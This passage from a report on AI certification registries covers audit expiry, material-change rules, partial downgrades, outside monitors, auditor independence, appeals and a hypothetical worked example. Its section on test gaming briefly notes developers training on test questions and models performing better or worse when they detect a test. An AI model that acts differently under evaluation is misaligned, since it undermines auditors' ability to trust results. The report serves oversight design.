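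Facchini's study measures how quickly an AI assessment can go out of date. In September 2025 he audited four models by having them decide how much to invest in fictional start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Within nine months, three were no longer available where he had tested them. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, kept its name, but a year later its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. New York City's hiring law lets an employer rely on a bias audit for up to a year, which would have been too long for all four models.

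The replacement models also preferred elite founders, but by different amounts. The gap shrank from about €32,000 to €21,000 for Google's models and grew from €31,000 to €75,000 for DeepSeek's. A registry could therefore keep a general warning about a family of models after the exact figures had expired. The study covers only one kind of decision and doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 changed, but it is direct evidence that a certificate can remain in place after the system it describes has changed.

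Under the live certification that Brundage and colleagues propose, each certificate would name the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access. It would also define in advance which changes are material, meaning big enough to require a new review. Developers would warn auditors before making changes. If a material change happened, the registry would automatically flag or lower the certificate until an auditor had reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues mention fixed time limits as an alternative, but a registry could use both.

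How often auditors checked something would depend on how fast it changes. They would examine slow-changing areas, such as management and security, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as how the model answers customers' requests, and alert the auditors if any of these moved outside the certified limits.

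The scheme depends heavily on what counts as a material change, and there is no agreed definition yet. Suppose a developer changes its product every week and an assessor needs three weeks to recheck it. The certificate would always be under review if every change were material, and a quarter of the time if one in twelve were. A practitioner interviewed for *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) warned against reassessing a system after every minor change. Buyers would learn as little from a status that was nearly always "under review" as from San Diego's nearly universal A.

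Under the FedRAMP rules launched in June 2026, a cloud software provider sorts each significant change into one of four types and can make most of these changes without the government's advance approval. National Law Review gives the definitions of adaptive and transformative changes. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Type of change | Meaning | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
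| Routine recurring | Regular upkeep | Adding phrases to a filter's list of banned requests |
| Adaptive | Adjusts existing components | Rewording the model's hidden instructions |
| Transformative | Adds, replaces or removes major components | Putting in a newly trained model |
| Change of certification class | Requires a new assessment | Selling the system for a riskier use |

Replacing a major part of a cloud service usually matters more than adjusting one, but that ranking may not suit AI. A reworded instruction can change a model's answers a great deal, and a developer can switch off a safety feature in seconds. A registry may have to define a material change by its effect instead. For example, it could rerun a fixed set of tests after each update and flag the certificate if the results moved by more than a stated amount. That is cheaper than a full assessment, but it would miss any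 change in behaviour that the tests did not cover.

Other proposals limit the effect of a change. *R-BED* (2026) describes a register in which each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on, such as the model, its tools or its monitoring, so a change to one component affects only the evidence that relies on it. Depending on the size of the change, the register may record it, ask a person to confirm the evidence or require a new test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) attaches to each assessment a machine-readable list of changes that would invalidate it, such as letting an AI agent take actions with more serious consequences. If many agents run on one platform, a material change to the platform cancels all of their assessments. Both proposals exist only as designs, so nobody knows how often they would wrongly flag a system.

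### Dated and partial downgrades

Chrome can punish a large CA without breaking the websites that already use it by distrusting only certificates issued after a set date. An AI registry could limit downgrades in more ways, by lowering the status of a single version, claim or use, or by warning new customers while giving existing ones time to move. A gatekeeper could take these steps when excluding a leading developer would be too disruptive.

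The main evidence for partial downgrades is that browser makers carried them out with little disruption. It is unknown whether a CA improves more under a partial penalty than under a threat of removal, because the CAs that Chrome sanctioned this way did not return to good standing.

Customers of an AI service also need the old version to stay available. A website owner keeps the file for a certificate issued before the cut-off, but a customer can't keep an online model that its developer switches off. Facchini found that developers promise at most six months' notice before retiring a model, that some promise none, and that they can edit the documents containing these promises at any time. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model when their policies said six. A registry could require a minimum notice period for a valid status.

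### Outside monitors, and a duty to answer them

Certificate transparency doesn't require anyone to monitor the logs, but outsiders found Fina's unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1 after the company's auditors had missed them. Fina then had to explain itself on a public website, because root programs require certificate authorities to answer for such incidents.

Outsiders such as Facchini also monitor AI developers. He detected the changes in GPT-4.1 and its rivals using 248,400 automated requests and no special access. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, a service that looks for changes in a model by checking its replies for a kind of fingerprint. They want more research on how reliable such methods are. Little research exists on whether outsiders can detect a change to a filter or to a model's instructions.

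Developers have no general duty to reply to such findings. A registry could impose one by borrowing the incident-reporting rules for certificate authorities. It would also need to protect the monitors. Brundage and colleagues warn that researchers who test a model's safety may break its terms of use and lose their accounts, and they recommend legal protection for people who test in good faith.

A monitor's finding about AI will often be less conclusive than one about a certificate. A single certificate for 1.1.1.1 that the address's owner did not request is enough to prove that it was wrongly issued. If a developer claims that its model helps with fewer than 2% of attempted cyberattacks, a single success proves little, and the monitor may need hundreds of attempts. Outsiders cannot check some other claims, such as a claim that staff watch the models the company uses internally. Brundage and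 colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers to cover some of these.

For the same reason, a registry is unlikely to get reliable counts of harm. Health departments in Los Angeles could at least count salmonella cases, but a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write better scam emails rarely tells anyone, and the victim does not know which model wrote them.

### Where people see the status, and who must have one

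Restaurant scores in Louisville and San Francisco had more effect once Yelp showed them, which is fairly good evidence for displaying a mark where people choose. For AI, that place might be a cloud marketplace listing, a government's purchasing system or the page where a software developer picks a model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests copying browser warnings about insecure websites.

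Someone using a shop's chatbot doesn't choose the model behind it, so the shop is the one that needs to see the model's registry status. Responsibility is unclear when several companies contribute to an AI system, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report found no well-developed guidance on which of them an auditor should ask about a given claim. The registry needs a rule about whose status to lower if, for example, the shop removes the developer's filter.

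Yelp users mistook hygiene scores for ratings of taste, and buyers could easily mistake an AI Assurance Level for a rating of safety. A registry entry should therefore state separately how closely the assessor looked and what the assessor found.

Some developers would prefer to stay out of a registry. Voluntary restaurant grades left large gaps in Maricopa County, and New York City's hiring law, which let employers decide whether the law applied to them, left even larger ones. Compulsory display of hygiene ratings in Wales and Northern Ireland worked much better.

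Because there are so few AI developers, non-participation would be easier to deal with than it is among restaurants. The registry's operator could create an entry for every developer above a size threshold and mark it "not assessed" until an assessment arrived. Buyers would then see which developers had submitted nothing, whereas a diner in England who sees no hygiene sticker can't tell whether the restaurant was rated badly. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason.

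This would not force anyone to be assessed, and a developer with no outside customers could ignore it. The pressure to be assessed would have to come from a purchasing rule or a law. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on independent safety assessments of the most advanced AI, so auditors would be tempted to rush if every developer needed a certificate within months.

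### Checks on the assessors

Firms that choose and pay their own assessors can shop for lenient ones. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, shows how serious this problem is and how to reduce it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial of 473 plants, run with the state regulator. About half carried on as before. The rest each got a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and an independent agency repeated some of the measurements on surprise visits. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

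Where plants chose their own auditors, the reports showed a pollutant within the legal limit 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements did. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 points, or about four fifths. Pollution also fell, making this one of the few experiments to show that a change in assurance reduced harm.

Gujarat had many of the safeguards that people propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors, limited each team to 15 plants a year, stopped firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running and could decertify those who filed false reports. Yet plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. The same auditors reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them. Accrediting good auditors is not enough if their clients can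 replace them.

Pollution fell only among the worst polluters, where the regulator was most likely to impose costly penalties. This suggests that honest reports work best when a gatekeeper is willing to act on them.

Computer security certification has recently faced a similar accusation. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes allegations that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence and sent clients to auditors who approved reports without real checks. Delve denies this and says that independent auditors are responsible for their own opinions. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the accusers' claim that 493 of the 494 reports they examined were nearly identical. Anyone who could compare the reports would have noticed such similarity quickly, which is an argument for publishing at least a standard summary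 of every AI audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They list other ways to pay auditors, such as an industry levy or payment by insurers, but recommend more research before choosing one. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for central payment, random assignment and repeat checks, although its design does not show how much each contributed. Performance pay, which began only in the second year, seemed to help separately.

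Copying this for AI would be harder. In financial auditing, a common benchmark treats a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% to 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% from each, so a firm that specialised in leading AI developers would struggle to stay below that. Random assignment might send a biology specialist to assess a company's computer security, and every repeat check would let more people see a developer's secrets. Repeat checks would work best on the parts of an audit that involve tests, like measuring a chimney, because two teams may reasonably disagree about a company's safety culture.

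### Keeping developers from gaming the tests

Developers could also learn the tests and train their models to pass them, as some CAs came to rely on linters that missed breaches of the rules. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors run tests where the company can't watch and that companies promise not to train on the questions. Auditors could also hide distinctive text in the test material and later check whether the model has learned it. Some models may behave better, or perform worse, because they detect a test, which Brundage and colleagues describe as a problem that auditors and companies still have to work on together.

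Secret tests make appeals harder, since a developer can't easily contest a question it has never seen. An arbitrator bound by confidentiality could read the questions on behalf of both sides. The registry could also publish old tests after replacing them, so outsiders could judge whether the tests were fair.

### Correction and appeal

D-Trust was worst on a published list of certificate authorities, but dropped off it after the researchers fixed a bug in their software. Any registry will make mistakes like this, and AI assessments are newer and less standardised than certificate checks. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct facts in a draft, respond to the conclusions and have its objections recorded in the final report, with arbitration for any remaining disputes.

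Appeals can favor the party being assessed. In New York, only restaurant owners appeal, so hearings tend to lower violation points and rarely raise them, and skilled representatives help the owners. AI developers would have far better lawyers than most auditors have. A registry could balance this by letting outsiders appeal too, such as a monitor with evidence that a status is too generous. It should also mark corrected entries as corrected and leave the originals visible, so readers can see how often the assessor was wrong and how often the developer won.

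### One entry from certification to renewal

Suppose a developer called Tarn sells a model that writes software. The model's entry in an AI registry covers three claims: that the model refuses to help with cyberattacks, that Tarn protects it from theft, and that staff monitor its use inside the company. To meet the first claim, the model may help in at most four of 200 simulated attempts (2%).

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who acts | Status of the cyberattack claim |
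|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The assessor certifies version 3.0, and Tarn logs its manifest | Assessor, Tarn | 3.0 valid until 31 August |
| 10 May | Tarn releases version 3.1, and its manifest does not match the certified one | Tarn, then the registry's software | 3.1 under review |
| 11 May | A health ministry stops placing new orders for 3.1 | Public buyer | 3.1 under review |
| 4 June | A draft report finds that 3.1 helped in 14 attempts | Assessor | 3.1 under review |
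| 11 June | Tarn shows that four of the 14 answers were harmless | Tarn, then the assessor | 3.1 under review |
| 14 June | The final report counts 10 attempts, or 5% | Assessor, registry operator | 3.1 lowered to "not met" |
| 5 July | Tarn releases version 3.2 with a stronger filter | Tarn, then the registry's software | 3.2 under review |
| 26 July | In new tests, 3.2 helps in three attempts, or 1.5% | Assessor, registry operator | 3.2 valid until 31 August |

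The claims about theft and internal monitoring stay valid because neither depends on the version. Customers who kept version 3.0 are unaffected as long as Tarn keeps it running. The flag on 10 May does not imply that Tarn did anything wrong, whereas the change on 14 June records a failed test. If the registry had shown both as a drop from A to B, a buyer could not have told them apart. Version 3.1 stays marked "not met" after July, so a customer who never updated can still see that result.

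The restored status is less certain than it looks. A model that really helped with 3% of attacks would still stay within the 2% limit in about 28% of 200-attempt tests. If Tarn could run the test three times without changing anything and count only the best result, the model would pass about 63% of the time. The registry should therefore publish the result of every run. With 1,000 attempts per test, the chance of passing a single run falls to about 3%, but the test costs five times as much.

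The automatic flag in May also relied on Tarn's honesty. Had Tarn released version 3.1 under the old name without logging it, the registry's software would have found nothing to compare, and the ministry would have kept buying. A monitor might have noticed a change in the model's answers weeks later. The registry could then have treated the unlogged release as a breach and lowered Tarn's status, whatever later tests showed about the model.
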